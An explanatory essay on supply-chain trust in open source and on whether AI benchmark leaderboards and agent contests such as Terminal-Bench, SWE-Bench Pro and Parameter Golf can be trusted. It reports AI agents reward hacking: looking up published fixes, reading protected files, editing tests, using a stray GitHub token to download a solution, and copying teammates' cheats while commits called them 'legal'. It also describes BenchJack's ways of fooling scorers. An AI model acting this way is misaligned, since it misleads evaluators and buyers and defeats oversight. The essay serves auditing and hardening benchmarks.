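Signed provenance is a cryptographic record of which account or build system produced a piece of software, and from what source. Eugene Neelou of the security company Wallarm, quoted in CSO Online, recommends provenance and "auditable contributions" instead of assumptions about contributors' intentions. Signatures make releases harder to forge and help investigators trace the damage afterwards. But *Release signing can make a second WordPress update server safe to use* (Robertson, 2026) notes that a signature shows only which key signed an update. It can't show whether the key's owner used it or whether the code is safe. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) reports that attackers steal credentials from trusted publishing systems. A malicious release could then carry a valid signature.

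### Accounts that projects already trusted

The columnist Chiang cites xz and the Shai-Hulud worm to argue that limits on strangers reduce the number of bad submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. Shai-Hulud spreads by stealing publishing credentials and using them to release infected versions of more software packages. Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, traces an outbreak across hundreds of packages to one compromised account.

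Nx merged Kai Gritun's code in February. In May, one of Nx's own contributors installed a malicious package that had been online for 77 minutes. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that credentials stolen through the package contributed to a malicious release of the Nx Console extension a week later.

Chiang's objection is convincing for Shai-Hulud, because no rule about newcomers can stop an attack from a colleague's account. It is less convincing for xz, because Jia Tan was once a newcomer too. The web browser project Ladybird stopped taking code from outsiders in 2026, partly for this reason. Its leader, Andreas Kling, argued that effort used to be "a reasonable proxy for good faith" but no longer is, according to The Stack's *Cult browser project cuts off community committers*. codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* quotes the project's concern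 about "patient, well-resourced campaigns" to win maintainers' trust. Closing the project to outsiders stops attackers from earning trust by contributing code, but Ladybird now has to find future maintainers some other way, and a thief could still take over an existing maintainer's account.

Volume and trust are also harder to separate than Chiang suggests, because the same people have to look for both slop and sabotage. DataFusion had 500 open requests by mid-October, and maintainers with that many to review are likely to read each change less carefully. A cap on requests can therefore improve security a little by giving them more time. Chiang worries that projects will treat such limits as a security measure in themselves.

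Chiang thinks projects need more review capacity and better control over permissions, and wants outsiders to share the reviewing and get credit for it. The xz case supports involving outsiders, since Andres Freund, the engineer who found the backdoor, was not one of the project's maintainers. Tighter permissions help regardless of who is behind an account. For example, if two people have to approve every release, a thief with one stolen account can't publish alone.

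Delaying the installation of new packages helps in a similar way, because it gives other people time to discover malicious ones. Nx had set a seven-day delay, which would have blocked the 77-minute-old package. But the project's version of its package manager was too old to support the setting, so it ignored the delay and installed the package.

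## What makes a leaderboard entry valid

A leaderboard entry is valid if the system earned its score by doing the tasks, it worked under the same conditions as the other entrants, and outsiders can check both. Organisers need each score to be right because people use the scores to choose products. They have less reason than open source maintainers to care who submitted an entry, because they don't have to maintain entries after accepting them.

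Whether an entry has done the task depends on what the organisers wanted to measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, considers whether a solution went against the evaluator's intent, according to its parent agency, NIST. It does not consider whether the model broke a written rule or should have known better. A model that copies a bug fix from a file the organisers forgot to delete may not have disobeyed any instruction, but its score no longer shows that it can fix bugs. Such loopholes also disadvantage models that do the task as intended.

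Conditions include time limits, tools, the number of attempts and human help. For one set of contests, Terminal-Bench (2026) requires logs showing that no person gave the agent guidance or code. LLVM, by contrast, requires a person to have read everything an agent sends.

SWE-bench uses old bugs as a stand-in for new ones, which have no published fix. An agent that scores well by looking up old fixes may be no help with new bugs, so looking them up is considered cheating, even though any sensible programmer would use a fix found online. Some benchmarks allow a lot of this kind of reuse. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long engineering jobs, lets them reuse public methods and code.

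An entry can be invalid because of its submitter, because of what the agent does during the run, or because the benchmark accepts incorrect work. Even if every score is correct, a ranking can mislead when entrants publish only their best results.

### Submitters who change the test

Terminal-Bench ranks agents on tasks done by typing commands, such as recovering lost data. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted an agent called OB-1 that seemed to take first place. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the company had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, although the limit for most was five. The change lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, shortened it for three and left two unchanged. The organisers believed it was an honest mistake. They replaced the score with a footnote and asked for a new run, and a day later OB-1 was back in first place with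 the correct limits.

OB-1 also appears in a later Terminal-Bench notice, this time because its program contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The organisers removed it, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. They also removed QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, because QuantFlow had uploaded each task's tests with it. QuantFlow said the files were left over from its own testing setup, and the organisers invited it to resubmit. QuantFlow's explanation is plausible, but the encrypted solutions in OB-1 are hard to explain as an accident.

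In the notice, the organisers use the word "cheating" only for submitters who alter the benchmark to their advantage or give their agent information about particular tasks, and they take such entries down. When the agent itself exploits a loophole, they call it reward hacking and score that run as zero, but keep the rest of the entry.

A third agent, ForgeCode, is harder to classify. It begins each job by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. The organisers scored those runs as zero. That was fair if the agent looked for the solutions unprompted, but lenient if its makers intended the note-taking step to be used this way, and you can't always tell which from a transcript.

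Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases more widely with Meerkat, a tool that searches large collections of transcripts. They found cheating in at least 28 submissions across nine benchmarks. Some of these may be entries Terminal-Bench had already dealt with, and the count doesn't show what share of all submissions involved cheating. Still, the problem affects too many benchmarks to be the fault of one careless group of organisers.

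### Agents that find the answer

CAISI used an AI tool to search transcripts of its own past tests for cheating, and people then confirmed each successful case. CAISI reports that successful cheating was fairly rare. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found a published answer online in three instances and o3 in one. On SWE-bench Verified, each model attempted 498 tasks once. o3 passed two after reading a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed five, worth about one percentage point of its score, with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the bug.

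Attempts were much more common. All 14 models CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess at least one answer without solving the challenge, and none succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scorer restores the original tests before grading. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, and the results, published in late 2025, cover models that are now old.

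*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports far more cheating with newer models than earlier audits found. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Without any instruction against cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so models solved only 26.1% of attempts honestly. Kouremetis compares this with earlier audits of Cybench, in which NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs and Meerkat found it in 3.4% of successful transcripts. The denominators differ, since NIST's includes failed runs, but that can't explain a gap this large. Newer models are also better at finding answers, and Dreadnode checked each transcript individually.

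The best evidence on how much leaks matter for a ranking comes from experiments on SWE-Bench Pro that run a model in the usual setup, then close the leaks and run it again. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified and has 731 public tasks. Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* summarises a September 2026 experiment in which Zheng and colleagues tested seven models this way. To close the leaks, they removed the project's later history, hid the answer files, anonymised the task names and blocked the network. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a similar comparison by Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own model, Composer.

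| Model | Usual setup | Leaks closed | Change in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 | Jain |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.8% | 57.3% | −21.5 | Vaughan |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 | Jain |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | 49.1% | −0.9 | Vaughan |

In Zheng's experiment, GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrank from 29 points to eight. GLM-5.2 was still the better model, but anyone who paid extra for it because of the 29-point lead would have been misled. Its developer, Z.ai, had acknowledged that the model learned to read protected files during training, and had tried to train the behavior out. Cursor's study found the largest drop for its own model, Composer, and Cursor had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

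An agent that looks up an answer could often have worked it out. Cursor's auditing tool judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes. Scoring all of those as zero would have given the model about 32%, but it scored 73% when the leaks were closed. Some leaks may have remained, and the model may have remembered some fixes from training, but it evidently could do many of the tasks it had cheated on. Terminal-Bench's rule of scoring such runs as zero is therefore a reasonable penalty, but it gives a poor estimate of ability. A better estimate requires a new run with the leaks closed.

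Closing the leaks can also change a leaderboard's rankings. On the leaderboard run by Superconductor, which sells coding tools, Composer 2.5 fell from 8th to 16th after the company locked the projects' histories and corrected the affected runs. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents because some models were copying fixes, and Codex with GPT-5.5 then overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The replacement test had different tasks, which may explain part of that change. Its maker, Datacurve, had published evidence of cheating on SWE-Bench Pro, VentureBeat reports, and stood to gain from the switch.

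These rates may already be out of date. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

### Scorers that accept wrong work

A scorer can pass bad work even when nobody is trying to cheat. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, reports that a scorer on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey that takes 63 minutes.

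Audits disagree about how often tests let incomplete work pass. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Its AI-assisted review flagged 30 tasks (4.1%) for letting incomplete work pass, while software engineers reviewing the same tasks flagged 69 (9.4%). Zheng and colleagues corrected 102 tasks, but only three for this reason. In 75 of them, the tests had rejected good solutions.

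Tests that reject correct work lower scores, so a flawed benchmark doesn't necessarily make systems look better than they are. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks it audited, mainly tests of this kind. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, cite that audit as evidence of the opposite flaw, tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

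In April 2026, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to fool the scorers of eight well-known benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on five, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, all without solving a task.

The researchers then automated the search with a program called BenchJack, in which a coding agent reads a benchmark's code, lists its weaknesses and tries to exploit them. The attacks had to run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model being tested. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them. It could exploit only some of the tasks in the tenth, AgentBench.

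Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight types:

- The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can interfere with grading.
- The answers are within the agent's reach.
- The scorer runs code or commands that the agent supplied.
- An AI judge can be swayed by instructions hidden in an answer.
- The scorer looks for matching text too loosely.
- The scoring rules reward something easier than the task.
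- The scorer trusts a report, such as a list of test results, that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

The most damaging flaws were a shared environment and misplaced trust in reports, because one weakness of either kind can expose every task. Most of the other flaws affected a single task and barely changed the total.

### What could be exploited and what was

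The Berkeley results show that benchmarks have vulnerabilities, but they contain no evidence that any leaderboard entry exploited them. An entry that used one of these attacks on every task would look suspicious, because it would score nearly 100% where the best honest systems score much less. A submitter could use an attack on only a few tasks, but reviewers would need transcripts to detect that.

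Studies of sets of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench show how far the answers to the two questions can differ. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat but didn't let them read the scorer's code. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a new family of open models, includes an audit of the developers' own ordinary test run.

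| What the agent had | How much it exploited |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's code and orders to break it (Wang and colleagues) | Nearly all 89 tasks |
| Only the task and orders to cheat (Zhong and colleagues) | 13 of 89 tasks |
| Only the task, in a normal test (*K2-Horizon*) | 24 of 500 passes, on 10 tasks |

Only the last row bears on a published score, and it would lower this model's score by about a twentieth. The model's developers produced this result, using another company's model as the judge. In one of the 24 runs, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found a GitHub access token, and used it to download the benchmark's own solution. In eight others, the task's setup files contained the expected answer in plain text.

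The 4.8% figure can't be assumed to hold for other models. Entrants on the same board can differ as much as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on SWE-Bench Pro, and agents will look up fewer answers on a board that blocks internet access than on one that allows it.

### Publishing the best of many results

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is about Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A few companies could privately test several versions of a model there before releasing one, and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if every vote behind a published score was genuine, a competitor who entered one model once had not competed under the same conditions.

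The advantage comes partly from luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 27 will score about two points above its true level. With ten versions the inflation is about 1.5 points, so most of it comes from the first few extra versions. Some versions usually are better than others, and choosing the best of those is ordinary product development. The inflation from luck disappears if the company chooses a version privately and then has it scored again from scratch.

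Companies can also choose which tests to report, and no check on an individual entry can detect the results they left out. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for its predecessor, without describing the tasks or giving any competitor's score. Reiter (2025) argues that large developers adjust even respected benchmarks and their rules to raise their own scores.

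### What each repair can catch

Organisers have several ways to make entries more reliable, and each leaves some failures untouched.

| Repair | Submitter supplies answers | Agent looks up answers | Agent tampers with scorer | Scorer accepts wrong work | Only best result published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring out of the agent's reach | No | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Public transcripts | Often | Mostly | Mostly | Sometimes | No |
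| Organisers repeat the run | Only with new tasks | Only if they close the leaks | No | No | Yes, if they publish every run |
| Attack-and-fix loops | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No |

In version 3.0, Terminal-Bench's organisers moved scoring out of the agent's reach. The agent works in one container, a sealed-off software environment, and the organisers copy its finished files into another, where the scorer runs. If they correct a scorer, they can grade the saved files again without paying for a new run. The organisers say this separation prevents many kinds of reward hacking. It doesn't stop an agent from submitting a solution it found online, because a copied solution is still correct.

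For that problem, the organisers instruct agents not to look for solutions and call the instruction "surprisingly effective". Kouremetis had more mixed results. A stern warning that listed the forbidden behaviour cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with at least one of the warnings than without any. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the organisation now runs its coding tests entirely offline. This is more reliable, but it also removes documentation that a programmer would normally use.

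Separating the scorer from the agent takes volunteers little work if they do it from the start. Rebuilding an old benchmark takes a lot of work, because someone has to decide for every task which files the agent should hand over and make the scorer work with those files alone. There is no easy alternative. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, nearly all the original attacks stopped working, but a second round of attacks broke most of the benchmarks in new ways, and the patches failed where the agent and the scorer ran together.

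### Reading the transcripts

Public transcripts let outsiders help organisers check entries. The SWE-bench project publishes logs of its entries, and CAISI notes that when users discovered in 2025 that agents could read future fixes in a project's history, they could use these logs to check how much this had affected existing scores. According to Wang and colleagues, transcripts also showed that IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose makers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from project histories.

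There are far too many transcripts for volunteers to read. By late February 2026, the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard had 27 entries with 10,947 runs in total (simonw, 2026, *Terminal Bench 2.0*). Reading the transcripts of all these runs, at five minutes each, would take more than 900 hours.

Randomly checking transcripts helps only when cheating is frequent. If 37% of passing runs involve cheating, as in Dreadnode's tests, a reader needs to check about seven passing transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The number rises to about 60 if the rate is 4.8%, as for K2-Horizon, and to about 1,000 if it is 0.3%. A volunteer with one afternoon will therefore probably miss a model that cheats only occasionally.

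Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts for every passing run and has an AI judge read them all. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several methods with human review and found an AI judge highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, while extra hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead puts solutions in a folder marked off limits, so a program can detect cheating by checking whether the agent accessed it.

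The judge saves the organisers reading time, but they still have to handle disputes. Terminal-Bench lets submitters challenge the judge's findings, and a company about to launch a product probably will. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of honest passes, an entry with 350 of them produces seven disputes. CAISI reduces such errors by combining several AI reviewers and giving them the intended solution, which multiplies the computing cost. Terminal-Bench plans to publish its judge so that entrants can check their own work first, which would shift some of the cost to them.

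Transcripts have limits as well. Entrants who run their own agents could edit the logs before submitting them. An agent with access to hidden answers may appear to write the correct code on its first attempt, which a very good agent sometimes does too. Stein and colleagues found that some failures show up only when a reviewer compares many transcripts. Companies may refuse to publish logs that reveal how their product works, and a leaderboard that requires them will lose those entries.

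### Running the tests again

When organisers repeat a run themselves, they know the time limits, the tools and the number of attempts. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, did this for SWE-Bench Pro with the leaks closed and the same simple harness for every model. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, reports 50.5% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, where OpenAI had reported 57.7%. With OpenAI's own harness, Codex, the model scored 54.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. A gap between a company's score and an independent one is therefore weak evidence of cheating, since the harness alone can change a result by several points.

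A repeated run also reproduces any cheating built into the entry. If the organisers had run OB-1 again with the encrypted solutions inside, it would have earned the same undeserved score. To catch this, organisers need tasks that the submitter has never seen, which somebody has to write and keep secret.

The computing is a serious expense for a volunteer group. CAIS needed 731 containers, built from 2.3 terabytes of files, and gave each one eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in its leaderboard run on version 4.0, and Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. Even at ten cents per million tokens, Sonnet 5's run would cost over $2,000, and a popular board may have dozens of entries.

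Terminal-Bench pays for its runs with grants from the Laude Institute and from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI, four companies whose models could be ranked. This is better than having each company report its own score, and with several rivals paying, none can easily demand favours. But a small developer who can't contribute may wait longer for a place, and the organisers might find it awkward to remove a sponsor's entry.

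The organisers save money by using version numbers to show which systems need to run again. If an update changes the tasks or the agent's environment, every system has to run again. If it corrects only the scorer, the organisers regrade the saved files, and if it changes only the documentation, the old results remain valid. The tasks still need maintenance. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions had become public.

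### Attacking the benchmark first

Organisers can also find the weaknesses before entrants do. Zhong and colleagues designed a loop in which one AI agent tries to pass a task without doing it, a second changes the scorer to block the trick, and a third checks that a legitimate solution still passes. The agents repeat this until the first one fails or reaches a set number of rounds.

The loop worked very well on KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for fast programs for graphics chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, both stronger than the models in the loop, exploited the original scorer in 76% and 61% of attempts, but neither could exploit the repaired one. The loop was less effective on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where Gemini's rate of successful exploits fell from 39% to 17%, or from 50% to 39% when the researchers gave it descriptions of known tricks. All the KernelBench tasks share one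 scorer, so a repair made for one task protects the rest, whereas each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests. BenchJack's version of the loop reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10% on four benchmarks with sound designs, and to zero on two of them.

Of the four repairs, this one probably gives volunteers the most benefit for their effort, because they do it once per version rather than once per entry. Zhong's team stopped the KernelBench loop after about 24 hours. But repairs can shut out honest entrants. To save time on KernelBench, the team checked each repair against only one reference solution, and the loop blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code that this solution didn't use. An organiser who relied on the loop alone might not learn of such a mistake until an entrant complained. New models will also find tricks that the old attacker missed, so volunteers will have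 to repeat the work.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score should come with the results of a manual review of the benchmark, a list of requirements that the tests assume but the tasks omit, the steps taken against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, readers should also see a score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same from companies that advertise scores on private benchmarks, and criticises OpenAI for announcing that SWE-Bench Pro was broken without publishing which tasks it found faulty.

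The second score is the most useful item for a buyer. A reader who saw GLM-5.2's scores of 78.8% and 57.3% side by side would know to ask why they differed. But the list mainly covers the benchmark. To catch an entry like OB-1's, organisers would also need the entrant's harness and transcripts. A statement of how many runs the entrant made would help against selective reporting, if the entrant told the truth.

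*OWE-Bench* comes close to meeting this standard. AI reviewers read every run in the audit, and people checked each suspected exploit against the agent's commands. The published data include every deliberate attempt, successful or not, and eleven borderline cases the researchers decided not to count. An entrant who disagrees with a finding can look up the exact step.

A volunteer group can't do all of that for every entry, and a strict norm would leave only the boards with rich sponsors. The fairest way to share the work is to make entrants produce most of the records. They already pay for their runs, so they can also pay for an AI judge to read the transcripts, then submit its findings with their score. The organisers would check a sample and leave an entry off the board until its records were complete. This suits boards that receive a few entries a month from companies, but it would be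 much harder in a live contest where agents submit thousands.

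## Leaderboards where agents compete

AI agents now compete in contests as well as being tested on benchmarks. An agent called ALE-Agent took first place among 804 participants in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, an optimisation programming contest, using $1,300 of computing. Sakana AI, the company that built it, calls this the first known win by an AI agent in a major contest of this kind. A person's rank is good evidence of that person's skill, but ALE-Agent's win depended on its models, its harness, the engineers who designed it and its computing budget, and the rank doesn't show how much each contributed.

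### What a rank measures

Giving every entrant the same resources can make a ranking more informative. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a contest in which teams submit only configuration files, such as prompts, tools and limits. The organisers run every entry with the same Gemma 4 model, on the same four graphics chips and within the same 12 hours, so the ranking compares harnesses.

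Even then, luck affects the order. The public leaderboard shows how many of 58 tasks an entry solved, and an entry's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. The gap between two equally good entries therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.1 tasks, so a two-task lead is weak evidence that one entry is better. Teams may submit once a day. If a team submitted the same entry every day for 30 days, its best score would be about three tasks above the entry's true level.

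USACOArena, the contest in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026), charges agents credits for using their models and for hints. Each agent competed five times, and the results report its average spending next to its score, so readers can see whether an agent did well partly by spending more credits.

Most contests limit less than this. OpenAI's Parameter Golf limited the computing used for the final training run but not for the experiments before it.

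### Parameter Golf

OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026, partly to find people to hire. Contestants had to train the best small language model they could. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia chips made for AI. Everyone used the same collection of web text and entered by pull request on GitHub.

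The score measured how well the model predicted text it had not trained on, in bits per byte, where lower is better. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The higher the probability it gives the correct piece, the lower its score. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244, according to *OpenAI Parameter Golf*, an account by Runpod, which supplied the computers. That score is equivalent to giving each correct byte a probability of about 43%.

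*Parameter Golf* (2026), an analysis of 2,037 pull requests from the contest, puts the best verified score at 1.058, or about 48% per byte. Much of the early improvement came from fixing a starting model that OpenAI had deliberately left simple. Most of the gains contestants reported for particular techniques shrank when the researchers remeasured them among competitive entries.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using coding agents. Agents and $1 million of sponsored computing helped less experienced people take part. But many entries were small changes to the leading ones, and hundreds sometimes arrived in a day. The organisers couldn't read them all without delaying the leaderboard, so they built a bot on Codex that flagged entries for a person to review. They also reran every entry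 on the record leaderboard. Contestants also helped one another, and one contestant and their agent ran a bulletin that explained the leading methods.

Agents were very welcome in the contest, even though OpenAI's contest terms exclude submissions "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means". This is probably standard contest wording that nobody adapted. A contestant who took it literally and avoided agents would have been at a serious disadvantage.

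### How invalid ideas spread

OpenAI reports that when an entry outside the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and kept pursuing it. The clearest example involves n-gram caches. An n-gram is a short sequence of words or word pieces, and the cache records which piece followed each sequence earlier in the text. This helps with repetitive passages such as cookie banners and legal notices.

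In *Record*, a pull request from 26 March, RoyiRa (2026) used such a cache and claimed a score of 0.1003, equivalent to giving each correct byte a probability of 93%. The commit listed Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, and the description included a table of the contest's limits with "Pass" in every row. An organiser rejected the entry because the cache used the correct next piece to decide how to adjust the model's prediction.

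This is wrong because the probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Suppose five pieces of text could come next, and the program would raise the probability of whichever one is correct to 90%. It would always appear to have predicted well, but the five probabilities it would have given add up to 450%, so it hasn't made a prediction.

Idan3011 (2026) claimed a score of 0.3922 for another entry. A second contestant corrected the probabilities, reran the entry and got 1.5134, which is worse than the score of OpenAI's starting model. Idan3011 closed the pull request the same day.

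The organisers banned these caches on 27 March, according to *Return to the Competition*, independent consultant Maio's account of taking part. The next day, another contestant added RoyiRa's phrase cache to their own code. The commit, co-authored by Claude Sonnet 4.6, described the method as "proven" and "legal". The new version combined the counts with the model's predictions differently, possibly to get around the problem. A third contestant was testing whether longer phrases would make the cache work better.

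People also knowingly pursued doubtful ideas. The ban ruled out Maio's own n-gram entry, and in April Maio tried SLOT, which leaves the trained model unchanged but adjusts a small set of extra numbers for each passage during evaluation. This brought the score from 1.1229 to 0.7406, but SLOT tuned those numbers on the same text it was about to predict. When Maio limited it to text the program had already scored, the result was 1.1775, no better than without SLOT. By then another contestant had copied Maio's entry, compressed the model better and reached 0.7271. Neither score can have stood, since the best verified one was 1.058.

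Maio complained that the official leaderboard hadn't changed since 19 March, so contestants couldn't tell where they stood. They could still see the scores that others claimed in open pull requests, and their agents could read the code. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a team of agents for the challenge that was given a library of pull requests for reference. A late ruling on an entry is a bigger problem when hundreds of agents may have already studied it.

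### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, using six leading models, on how agents respond to one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

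Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In the team experiments, agents could open a file with their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The table shows how often agents using this model cheated. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
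|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |

Agents also started cheating without an example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence.

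Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents and let every agent see unlabelled code from six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation. A fresh agent that took over with only the first one's notes was hardly more likely to cheat, so the example in front of an agent seems to matter more than any lasting habit.

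Vaid's results fit some of what happened in Parameter Golf. Contestants' agents could read pull requests that paired working code with an impressive claimed score, and both stayed visible after the pull request was rejected. Such a pull request gives agents a method and a sign that it improves scores. Vaid's agents often copied cheats that the record showed as rejected. In Parameter Golf, new agents kept finding the same pull requests, so the copying didn't depend on any agent remembering its earlier work.

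The experiments explain less about why contestants thought the entries were valid. Vaid's agents had a clear rule, and no honest solution could pass. In Parameter Golf, honest entries could improve the score, and Maio quotes the rules as leaving evaluation methods "unrestricted". The commit that described the phrase cache as legal may have been an honest mistake. People were also involved and stood to gain a job interview, and Maio kept improving SLOT despite having doubts about it. Contestants normally copy the leading entries, so much of this would probably have happened even if agents had no special tendency to imitate cheating, although the agents made it happen faster.

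The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so Vaid's result may not hold in other settings or for other Claude models.

The most useful finding for organisers may be that the timing of warnings matters. When the record carried no labels, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to two. A warning did little after the system had accepted a cheat. A contest should therefore mark a surprising score as unconfirmed as soon as it arrives, without waiting for someone to check it.

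### Aiden's seven records

The most successful contestant in Parameter Golf was Aiden, an agent built by the company Weco. Nearly all the details come from a talk by Weco's chief executive, *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (Jiang, 2026), which presented the result partly as an advertisement for automated research. According to the talk, Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments over 22 days and set seven of the 47 official records, while the most successful human contestant set three.

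Aiden read research papers, other people's pull requests and the logs of its own experiments, then tested ideas in private. It opened a pull request only if the result passed an internal quality gate, which checked that the entry followed the rules and that the gain wasn't noise. Jiang doesn't explain how the gate worked. 28% of Aiden's submissions reached the leaderboard, which implies that it made only about 25, or one for every 50 experiments. Weco paid for the other 49, and the organisers never had to review them. Maintainers of open source projects would be much happier with agents if more operators screened submissions this way.

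Jiang says Aiden's 28% rate is about six times the community's average. But 47 records from 2,000 submissions is 2.4%, which would make Aiden's rate about 12 times the average, so Jiang must have counted the submissions differently. His slide also lists 11 contributors whose records add up to at most 28, not 47. The seven records are easier to check, because each was a public pull request that OpenAI reviewed and reproduced.

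Some of those records may have been very small improvements. *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix* (cocohearts, 2026), posted by an organiser in late April, applied a cutoff of p < 0.25. An entry could count as a record if luck alone would produce such a gain less than a quarter of the time. This loose standard makes the exact number of records less meaningful for every contestant.

For one of its records, Aiden found a technique called gated attention in a paper from the Qwen research group and added it to its model. This improved the score from 1.0719 to 1.0680 but pushed the entry over the 16-megabyte limit. Aiden then stored the model's numbers less precisely, which made the entry valid again but lost almost all of the gain, leaving the score at 1.0718. Then another contestant posted CaseOps, a new way of splitting text that handles capital letters separately. Aiden spent about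 five days combining it with the other two changes and reached 1.0655.

Jiang says almost all the ideas behind Aiden's records came from people, including some ideas they had abandoned as too hard to implement. Others built on what Aiden published. Ten of its pull requests were each cited by at least ten other pull requests, while the next-highest contestant had seven with at least seven citations each. Jiang doesn't explain how Weco counted these citations. Citations measure reuse rather than quality, and people also cited RoyiRa's invalid entry. But OpenAI chose one of the pull requests from Aiden's account as a highlight of the contest, for improving an earlier contestant's method of compressing models.

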